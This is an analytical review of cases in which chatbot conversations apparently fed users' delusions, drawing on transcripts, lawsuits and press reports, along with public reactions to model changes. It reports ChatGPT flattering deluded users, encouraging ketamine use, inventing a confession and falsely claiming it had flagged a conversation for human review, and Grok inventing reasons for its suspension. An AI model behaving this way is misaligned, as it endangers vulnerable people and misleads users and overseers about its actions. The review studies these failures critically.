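The ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' model is vulnerable because she takes evidence seriously. A stubborn person who ignored everything the chatbot said would never spiral in this model, and neither would someone who used the chatbot only for recipes. The ideal reasoner therefore isn't quite an upper limit on how well people could resist, as Chandra and colleagues describe her.

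The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model never becomes deluded in the psychiatric sense. Even after she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false belief, twelve more replies for the truth than against it would return her to where she began. The model gives a convincing account of how a sensible person could arrive at a false belief with a chatbot's help. To explain why some people then cannot give it up, a theory needs something like belief inflexibility or self-sealing, which the model leaves out.

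### The objection that none of this is new

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, doubt that chatbots call for a new theory. They see chatbots as the latest of many media that people with psychosis have built into their delusions. If they are right, a chatbot's refusal only supplies the content of the delusion. The person was becoming ill anyway, and without a chatbot would have found evidence in something else, such as a newscaster's lapel pin. The history of influencing machines supports this view, as does Kapur's theory that the feeling of significance comes before the thing it attaches to.

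Olisaeloka and colleagues, like Sarma, warn that an existing vulnerability may lead to heavy chatbot use, so a record of long conversations followed by a delusion does not establish which came first.

Carlbring and Andersson concede that books and films do not converse, and that a fluent system that answers can seem to have intentions and can more easily go along with a delusion. Tong and colleagues make the same distinction when they call chatbots "media agents", which people treat as the source of a message, whereas older media only carried messages. Augustin and colleagues go further, suggesting as a working hypothesis that people may be moving from delusions about technology to delusions that they construct with it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

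A user who thinks that a chatbot's refusal was a response to her is right, because a program or a model rejected what she typed. Her case differs from that of a television viewer who thinks that a newscaster's lapel pin was meant for her, since the newscaster would have worn it whether or not she was watching. The user's mistake comes when she decides who wanted her message rejected and why, and she may already have asked the chatbot about this by then.

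## Journalism and court records

In May 2025 Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, told ChatGPT that he had received a message saying he needed mental help, "and then it magically deleted". ChatGPT replied, "That was the Pattern's hand — panicked, clumsy and desperate." The exchange appears in The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Torres gave the newspaper the transcript of that week, which was more than 2,000 pages long.

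Accounts like this one mix three kinds of evidence. A transcript records what the user and the chatbot wrote. Testimony is what users or their relatives say happened, often months later. An allegation is an unproven claim in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. In Torres's case, the transcript shows that he reported a vanished message and that ChatGPT blamed an enemy for it, but the only evidence that the message existed is his own word. A filter could have removed the message after it appeared. Torres could also have been mistaken, since by his own estimate he was chatting for up to 16 hours a day, and on ChatGPT's advice he had increased his intake of ketamine, a dissociative anaesthetic.

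### Torres and the confession

Torres had started by asking about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. He had just been through a difficult breakup, though he and his mother say he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others, and that the world had been built to contain him. It also called ketamine a "temporary pattern liberator". By the time the warning vanished, the conversation already included the idea of a hidden power that wanted to hold him back. The reply about the Pattern fit that story, in which the warning, though good advice, became a sign that the enemy was frightened.

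A much more ordinary problem finally shook his trust. He needed $20 to renew his ChatGPT subscription, and the chatbot's ideas for raising it, which included a script to recite to a co-worker and pawning his smartwatch, did not work. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote. ChatGPT answered, "You were supposed to break." It first said it had done this only to him, but when he kept pressing, it said there had been twelve others. It also claimed to be going through a "moral reformation".

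In this confession, ChatGPT almost certainly made up an explanation for its own behaviour. It mentioned the twelve victims only after Torres pushed for more, and Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who has tested chatbots as therapists, told the newspaper that ChatGPT was "just still being sycophantic". Torres had worked out that ChatGPT was misleading him, but when he asked why, its answer gave him a new false story in which he was the first person to survive the manipulation and expose it.

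When the article appeared, Torres thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality. Someone who believes this has reason to see any later change in ChatGPT's manner as an attack. Torres had sent an urgent message to OpenAI's customer support and received no answer. The New York Times does not report how he interpreted the silence, so his case provides evidence about a vanished message and a confession, but not about the effect of silence.

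Torres's message probably went unanswered because it looked like many others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Journalists were receiving similar messages, often because ChatGPT had told people to write to them.

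### When a persona disappears or returns

The same New York Times article describes Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida who had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with it, and transcripts show that he went on to discuss with it whether AI could be sentient. He fell in love with a persona called Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. In April he told his father, Kent, about the belief, and he wrote to ChatGPT about a "river of blood" in San Francisco. When his father told him that the AI was an "echo chamber", Taylor punched him.

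His father called the police, and Taylor took a knife from the kitchen. While he waited outside for the officers, he told ChatGPT "I'm dying today" and asked to talk to Juliet. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and offered crisis counselling. Taylor then charged at the police with the knife, and they shot him dead.

It is unclear from the published accounts what convinced him that Juliet was dead. He thought OpenAI had removed her from its system, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). An update, a refusal or the loss of early messages could have changed how she sounded. Or nothing odd may have happened, and her death may have come out of the fiction the two were writing. The published excerpts don't settle this, though the full transcripts might. He was also already seriously ill. The newspaper reported diagnoses of bipolar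 disorder and schizophrenia, while the Rolling Stone report that Nolan cites listed bipolar disorder, schizoaffective disorder and Asperger's syndrome.

The disappearance of a persona is better documented in the case of Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes how ChatGPT took the name Solara and told Small that she had lived many past lives. Transcripts that Small shared with the American radio network NPR show that it told her she would meet her soulmate at a particular place on the coast on 27 April 2025. Small went there, but nobody came to meet her.

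Small recalls that when she asked what had happened, ChatGPT answered in the generic voice of a new chat instead of Solara's. It said that if it had led her to expect something in real life, "that's actually not true. I'm sorry for that." Soon afterwards it returned to Solara's voice and said the soulmate had not been ready. Small had received an accurate correction and an excuse in the same window. The excuse came from the persona she trusted, and she believed in the soulmate for another four weeks.

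The belief ended after ChatGPT predicted a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop at 3:14 p.m. on 24 May, and again nobody came. The prediction was so specific that its failure was hard to explain away, and this time Small did not accept ChatGPT's explanation. She had long believed in past lives, so a claim about them seemed less strange to her than it would to many people, but she still gave up the part she could check.

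In May 2025 Rolling Stone reported that a man it called Sem had cleared his chatbot's memory, yet its persona seemed to come back. The software may have kept some notes elsewhere, or there may have been no stored memory, since a person who writes in the same way to the same model will often get a similar character in reply. Either could easily look like proof that the persona had a life of its own.

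*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes a man in upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. James, who asked NPR to use only his middle name, spent $900 on a computer setup to free the chatbot from OpenAI. He kept this secret from the company because, he said, "if they found out, they could shut it down".

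James's account is testimony, and it describes no anomalous chatbot behaviour. He suspected OpenAI because he believed it was holding a living being captive, and that belief also gave him a good reason never to ask the company anything. Part of his fear was realistic, because OpenAI can switch off a model and, as Bond notes, it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. If James had still believed in the captive then, the retirement would have matched his prediction.

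One man read a newspaper article about another ChatGPT user and recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs. A chatbot's claim that a user has awakened it is much less likely to be true if it tells other users the same thing.

### Allan Brooks and the unanswered warnings

The article that James read was about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario. In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent more than 300 hours talking with it and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. Brooks later sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) combines dated excerpts from the transcript with his account and his lawyers' claims about OpenAI's motives.

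With ChatGPT's help, Brooks wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, but they did not answer. His lawyers say he grew increasingly paranoid, and quote ChatGPT as telling him, "Real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable." It also told him that people were not replying because the discoveries were so serious.

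Security agencies probably don't answer most unsolicited messages like these, whether or not they are watching the sender. The silence was therefore almost no evidence of surveillance, but ChatGPT treated it as strong evidence. Brooks would have had trouble noticing this because he had no idea how many other people write to the National Security Agency about broken encryption.

But Brooks has also described the silence as helpful. According to Michigan Public, he became less certain when nobody responded. Both accounts may be true, since he could have been frightened at first and doubtful later. They may also differ because he had to show in his complaint that ChatGPT harmed him, while the radio interview was about his recovery. The complete transcript might show which reaction came first.

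Brooks then took his theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually said that the story was false. When he asked it to report what had happened, it said it would pass the conversation to OpenAI's staff immediately. He asked for proof, and ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

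None of this was true. Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, analysed the whole conversation and published his findings in October 2025. He told Nolan that ChatGPT's claims were so emphatic that he began to wonder whether it had gained this ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that it had not. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Adler writes that these "false promises" were among the most painful parts to read, because Brooks was trying to protect other users.

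The false promises could also have changed how Brooks interpreted OpenAI's silence. A user who knows that nobody at the company has seen his conversation has no reason to expect a call, but one who believes that safety staff are reading a high-severity report about him may easily take a week without news as a decision to ignore him or hide something. Nothing published shows that Brooks thought this, and by then he no longer believed in the mathematics.

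Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support staff. Adler found their replies largely generic or misdirected, with advice on personalisation settings. Brooks's lawyers say it took several emails to reach a person, who then acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Paul Hebert, who runs a group called the AI Recovery Collective, similarly alleges in a suit he filed in May 2026 that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications he sent about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer. Unlike most of the related complaints, his does not mainly allege psychosis.

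Brooks's lawyers are not always consistent about when to believe ChatGPT. They describe its claims about reporting him as made up, but they argue that its list of the harm he had suffered, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, indicates that OpenAI was aware of his condition. ChatGPT could have drawn the whole list from what Brooks had typed over three weeks. A chatbot's account of what its maker knows is weak evidence, whether in court or in a chat.

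Brooks's transcript alone is also not enough to separate the effect of an unanswered email from the effect of everything else ChatGPT wrote to him, because the flattery was so constant. Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label text automatically, over one conversation in which ChatGPT sent Brooks more than 200 messages. They flagged 83 per cent of the messages for excessive validation and more than 85 per cent for unwavering agreement.

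### An account closed and restored

The clearest record of a user confronting unexplained decisions by OpenAI comes from a lawsuit brought by his former girlfriend. She sued the company in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions and helped him to stalk her. *Complaint* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, describes him as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who believed that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him.

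Doe had no direct access to his chats. Her lawyers reconstruct what ChatGPT told him from reports it generated, his own descriptions, and emails between him and OpenAI on which he copied her. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of the conversations, but unusually good evidence of his correspondence with the company.

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him that it was closing his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", but did not describe the activity. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI wrote that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised, but gave no reason for the change.

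Edelson PC alleges that the reversal reinforced his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everybody else was wrong. His emails support this only in part. He complained that his account had been "accused of Mass Casualty Weapons and blocked", demanded an explanation and asked for compensation, as anyone whose account had been closed by mistake might do. He felt wronged, but he doesn't use the reversal as proof of his medical theory in the quoted emails.

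It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first decision, to close the account, was correct. In the view of his former girlfriend's lawyers, his arrest in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats confirmed that it was. But he had also filled his files with documents about the mass suffocation of unborn babies, and an automatic filter may have reacted to those. OpenAI could have told him what triggered the closure.

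An email he sent to Doe in July 2025 is better evidence of how he interpreted changes in ChatGPT's behaviour. ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", he wrote, but it "now recognizes my findings and scores me as a level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to thousands of hours of consistent input. He believed that ChatGPT had doubted him at first, then examined his evidence and been persuaded. Saved notes, a model update or ordinary sycophancy could each have produced the same change without any assessment of his evidence.

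In November he wrote to OpenAI that the medical industry had written its literature in a way that would keep ChatGPT from ever giving good information about breathing. Together, the two emails come close to a self-sealing belief, because he could credit ChatGPT's agreement to his evidence and blame its disagreement on sources the medical industry had corrupted. He also wrote in the November email that government agencies had responded to him with "nothing".

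### Stein-Erik Soelberg's printer

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. Most of the signs that troubled him came from the world around him, and he asked ChatGPT to interpret them.

*ChatGPT and AI accused of role in murder in first-of-its-kind suit* (Hawkinson, 2025) quotes two exchanges from the complaint. Soelberg told ChatGPT that a printer in his mother's home office blinked when he walked by. ChatGPT answered that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother was either knowingly protecting it or acting under "internal programming or conditioning". Both explanations ruled out an ordinary status light. When he described a glitch in a news broadcast, ChatGPT called it "a glitch in the visual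 matrix that is confirming your awakening".

Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* adds that Soelberg asked ChatGPT to decode receipts, shipping delays and mobile phone masts. An excerpt published by Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's own estate in a separate suit, suggests why he kept finding things to decode. ChatGPT told him that if a thousand people walked down a street, 998 would never look up, and that he was the one who would stop, study what was there and connect it to a "divine directive". He could then take noticing any ordinary object as a sign of his gift.

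Soelberg's case fits the older history of delusions about machines better than the other cases do. His mental health had been declining since 2018, and he might have found a sign in the printer without a chatbot. But the history of such delusions does less to explain how quickly and in how much detail the chatbot replied, or why it presented the printer as evidence against the woman he lived with.

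The excerpts are transcripts, but Soelberg chose which conversations to post on social media, and the lawyers then chose from those. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report the estate's claim that OpenAI has declined to give it the full chat history. The missing conversations matter because one of the complaint's strongest statements is that ChatGPT never offered him a benign explanation. He may well have posted the replies that excited him and left out any that suggested his printer was simply faulty.

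### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health in other ways. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Brooks's case, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the suit by Adams's estate has joined the group. One court in San Francisco will handle pretrial proceedings because the cases share questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

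More suits followed. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) describes a man who says that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and contributed to a suicide attempt. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a suit over an Alabama woman who had religious delusions and died after walking onto a motorway. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further cases, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* covers a suit that instead claims ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems.

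OpenAI has called the Soelberg deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it would review the court filings. In public, it has defended itself mostly by pointing to improvements. A spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, begun to encourage breaks in long sessions and worked with mental health experts on replies to people in distress. These changes may protect later users, but they do not address the claim that the earlier version was defective.

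OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate, arguing that the suit by his mother's estate covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. Hagens Berman still listed the case as active in November 2026.

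In Jane Doe's case, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for some weeks while the court considered a longer ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether ChatGPT had caused or worsened anyone's delusions.

A verdict for the plaintiffs might reveal little about unexplained chatbot behaviour. Brooks's lawyers base their case on flattery, stored memories and humanlike language, and partly blame the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model more sycophantic. They use his unanswered emails and ChatGPT's false reports as supporting detail. The chat logs may be the most useful material to come out of the lawsuits, if OpenAI has to hand them over and the courts make them public.

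Brooks helped to found the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people. Some of its members describe unsettling exchanges with other companies' chatbots, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies told NPR they were working to improve how their chatbots respond to people who need help.

### How these cases reach the public

Many of these stories were selected more than once. The people who wrote to The New York Times about their discoveries often did so because ChatGPT had told them to, so users whose chatbots never suggested alerting the press were less likely to come to reporters' attention. Editors then chose the most striking accounts. Lawyers similarly choose clients who suffered serious harm and whose records support a case against the defendant.

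Etienne Brisson, another founder of the Human Line, found early members by messaging people who had posted on Reddit about similar experiences. He contacted about 25 people and heard back from about 10, who reported six deaths or hospitalisations among them. Severe cases were therefore not hard to find in mid-2025, but these numbers cannot show how common they are among ChatGPT users.

Selection can also hide benefits. A contributor to *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that people often mention suicides linked to chatbots but never a study in which 3 per cent of the users interviewed volunteered that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The objection is fair, but it concerns suicide rather than delusions, and the study relied on self-reports collected in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Brooks's case is an example of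 a benefit involving delusions, since a second chatbot helped him escape the story he had built with the first.

Even a long transcript does not record whether the user was joking, what drugs he had taken or what his family had just told him. It may also omit the anomaly itself. If a filter removed the warning that Torres saw, the exported conversation might include his complaint about it but not the warning, and only OpenAI's internal records could confirm that the warning had existed.

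Testimony given after recovery has a different weakness. Members of the Human Line have read one another's stories and spent long hours studying transcripts together, which probably helps them recover. It may also lead them to remember their experiences in similar terms, so agreement between members' accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers' accounts.

All these cases also lack a comparison group. To find out whether vanished messages feed delusions, a researcher would need to compare how often delusions began or worsened among users who saw a message vanish and among similar users who did not. Reporters and lawyers start with people who became deluded and look back for events that might explain it. Someone who saw a warning vanish and blamed the software would have no reason to contact them. Heavy users are also likely to see more anomalies because they send more messages,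 so even if most deluded users had seen one, that would prove little.

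## How the public explained known malfunctions and model changes

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Eugene Torres saw a warning vanish. In a few other episodes, many people noticed the same odd behaviour at about the same time and the company later commented on the cause, so users' guesses can be compared with what had happened. Nobody assessed these people's mental health, but most were reacting to real changes, and there is little reason to think they were deluded.

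### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), someone asked about this on Reddit on 26 November. Other users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family that features in many old conspiracy theories, but Ars Technica found no evidence of one.

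Some people tested their explanations. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, one suggestion was that the name was a glitch token, a piece of text that a model handles erratically because it saw too little of it in training. A commenter objected that glitch tokens had not produced this error message, and that the name is common online. Another suggestion was that the name was blocked because a terrorist had used it as an alias. ChatGPT wrote that man's real name, Akhmed Chatayev, and stopped with an error only when the commenter asked about his aliases. A block aimed at him would presumably have covered his real name too.

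On 3 December, a week after the question on Reddit, OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". TechCrunch, which Mind Matters quotes, reported that it was an internal privacy tool. Ars Technica had found that the blocked names caused no trouble in the version that OpenAI sells to software developers, so the cause had to be a filter that ChatGPT applied to the model's output rather than the model itself.

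Five other names still stopped ChatGPT, and those blocks were probably deliberate. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, and after he threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had linked to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI quietly fixed the error with David Mayer's name but did not explain the others.

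Users who guessed that a complaint had caused the errors were probably right about Hood and fairly close about Mayer. No evidence supports the Rothschild theory, but OpenAI's statement did little to refute it because the company did not explain why the tool had picked out Mayer's name.

The filter also let strangers cause the error on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a mathematical equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user whose chat stopped because of such a picture would have been right to blame an unknown person. Anyone named David Mayer would also have been right to believe that ChatGPT reacted to his name.

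### Grok's accounts of its own suspension

On Monday 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform. *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) lists the answers Grok gave when users asked why. Grok called a screenshot of the suspension a fake, but elsewhere said X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In another English reply, it blamed answers that people had seen as antisemitic. In French it said it had quoted American statistics on homicide and race, and in Portuguese it suggested "bugs or mass reports".

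Grok also told a reporter from the news agency AFP, "Musk and xAI are censoring me," according to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". AFP found no official explanation, so the true cause is still uncertain. The London Economic relays a Rolling Stone report that Grok's last reply before the suspension was unrelated to Gaza and answered a user who had asked it to identify a woman in a pornographic video. That report doesn't establish the cause, but it doesn't support Grok's best-known explanation.

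Musk had an interest in playing the episode down, but he was probably right that Grok had no information about the cause, which would mean its answers about itself were made up. Someone who asked once, in one language, saw a single confident answer and could easily believe it.

The suspicion of censorship was plausible. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had changed Grok's instructions. The change made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

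During the South Africa episode that May, Grok told users that its "creators at xAI" had directed it to raise the subject. This was closer to the truth than its later explanations, probably because the edited prompt was part of the text the model received. But when the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have edited the prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" person. That was a guess, since a prompt doesn't normally record who changed it.

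### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o, the default for more than a year, from most users' menus. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled Reddit. Some users had lost a model they felt close to. Others suspected that ChatGPT, which now automatically chose a model for each question, was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker ones.

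The next day Sam Altman announced that the "autoswitcher", the program that makes this choice, had been down for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. Users who thought the answers had been worse had therefore noticed a real fault, and they learnt its cause within a day. Altman's statement does not show whether OpenAI also hoped to save money. Platformer's columnist assumes that AI companies will push users towards the cheapest option whenever they can.

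Within days of removing GPT-4o, OpenAI let paying users choose it again, and Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. By then the hashtag #keep4o had spread on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This claim had some basis, since a change of model does alter a persona. Alexander Taylor's belief that OpenAI had killed Juliet went much further.

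Lai also looked at what turned complaints into protest. Of 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also used the language of rights, choice and consent, compared with 15 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. Expressions of grief did not follow this pattern. Lai connects the result with reactance, the tendency to resist when somebody takes away a freedom. Reactance could make a user who has no delusions hostile to a company and quick to see bad motives in it. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 31 posts used such words, the whole collection came from 381 accounts, and people exaggerate in public.

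### The routing of emotional conversations

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer on an answer. On 27 September, a user on X published evidence that ChatGPT was switching models without telling anyone.

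A day later, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges. Technical data attached to the replies identified the model behind each one, and some had come from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The prompt "Distil that last reply for me" went to the normal model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the name of the persona in these chats, went to the safety model.

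The recorded model names are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, but weaker evidence of what triggered the switch. The second request added both praise and a name, so comparing the two requests doesn't show which addition mattered, and the preceding conversation may have differed too. Lex nonetheless calls the evidence "irrefutable" and accuses OpenAI of penalising harmless affection. The Decoder reports that other users confirmed similar switches, and it describes an apparent second hidden model for requests that might involve something illegal.

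Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing almost at once. He wrote that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The users who suspected a switch were right. OpenAI had announced the plan 25 days earlier, but users who missed that post could not have known. Users who had read it but were not in distress had little reason to think it applied to them.

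Users attributed different motives to OpenAI for the model changes. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users accused the company of using "secret safety routers" and deliberately moving them to inferior models. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that GPT-5 was answering while the screen still showed GPT-4o, and calls this "a betrayal, not an upgrade".

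In another post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user who had heard the official explanation from OpenAI's support staff still suspected a bug, because the chat stayed on the restricted model whatever the topic. This doubt was sensible, since Turley had described the switch as temporary. Someone with a self-sealing belief would have taken the support staff's answer as further proof of deceit.

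Similar complaints continued after later releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a GPT-5.1 user who complained that the chatbot ignored the model they had chosen and used "whatever it feels like".

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and later confirmed the retirement in its release notes. The company said it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

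Users who stayed with GPT-4o found the newer models colder and attributed this partly to guardrails that discourage close relationships with a chatbot. They had good reason to think OpenAI disapproved of such relationships. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that the company had listed a fall in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Only OpenAI knows whether this disapproval also influenced GPT-4o's retirement.

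A few OpenAI employees made matters worse. In November 2025, one who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." A user who already believed that OpenAI wanted her companion dead could now cite that post as evidence.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting peaked around the model's retirement. A language model sorted the posts by their main theme. Of those clear enough to interpret, 15.3 per cent were about how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it, and 7.9 per cent were about routing, safety filters and other interventions in the model's behaviour. Only 2.3 per cent discussed moving to an alternative. Wu drew no conclusions about the posters' psychological states, so the 15.3 per cent covers everything from annoyance at short notice to belief in a plot.

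### Which suspicions proved right

| Episode | A suspicion that spread | The explanation given | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| "David Mayer" error, November 2024 | A powerful man had his name removed | A tool flagged the name by mistake | 7 days after a question on Reddit |
| Grok's suspension, August 2025 | X punished Grok for its statements on Gaza | "A dumb error", with no details | Soon afterwards, from Musk, with no official account |
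| GPT-5's poor first day, August 2025 | OpenAI was sending questions to cheaper models | The program that chooses the model broke down | The next day |
| Changed replies in emotional chats, September 2025 | OpenAI was secretly switching models | OpenAI was testing a safety system that switches models | A general plan 25 days before users found the switch, and confirmation within about a day |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | OpenAI wanted to end attachments to the model | Few people still used it, and newer models had improved | 15 days in advance |

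People were usually right that something had changed or gone wrong, but less often right about why. After the September episode, users had good reason to suspect routing when their chatbot's tone shifted, but no new reason to think that anyone was targeting them.

These five episodes probably make the public look more perceptive than it is. A company has something to announce when a filter or a switch fails, but it rarely issues a statement when people wrongly believe a model has changed, so their mistake usually goes unrecorded and the complaint fades.

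Companies also do not always explain a real fault quickly. In 2026, Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing the corrections it invites readers to suggest. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) revealed this on 5 August. The queue had frozen around 24 April with more than 13,000 suggestions marked "in review", according to *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), and xAI had told users nothing. A contributor whose correction sat there for three months might well have suspected that somebody was suppressing it, even though the whole queue had stopped. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because nobody was conversing with the encyclopedia.

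None of this shows that unexplained changes make people ill. GPT-4o's removal could in principle help test that, because OpenAI imposed it on most users at once, regardless of their mental state. Researchers could compare how many delusions began or worsened in the weeks before and after. Lai and Wu counted posts rather than cases of delusion, and Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. In both studies, even the people who cared enough to post mostly expressed grief or anger, or demanded the model's return.

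### Groups built around awakened personas

In April 2025, people began announcing on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a survey of such posts that Adele Lopez published on the forum LessWrong that September, traces the wave to users of GPT-4o, some of whom posted from long-dormant accounts. Lopez suspects GPT-4o was almost the only model to adopt these "awakened" personas without encouragement, although a determined user could get one from nearly any model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that people have transferred the personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and other models. CivAI thinks most of the personas do harm by encouraging false beliefs and manic states, but people who post constantly about a persona may not be typical of those who have one.

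Groups formed on Reddit and the chat platform Discord. Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* describes people who call themselves Flamekeeper, Mirrorwalker or Echo architect. One of them, David, writes in his Reddit profile, "I am here to remind, to awaken." Gizmodo notes that the same themes recur in members' chats, including "recursion", "resonance" and especially the spiral.

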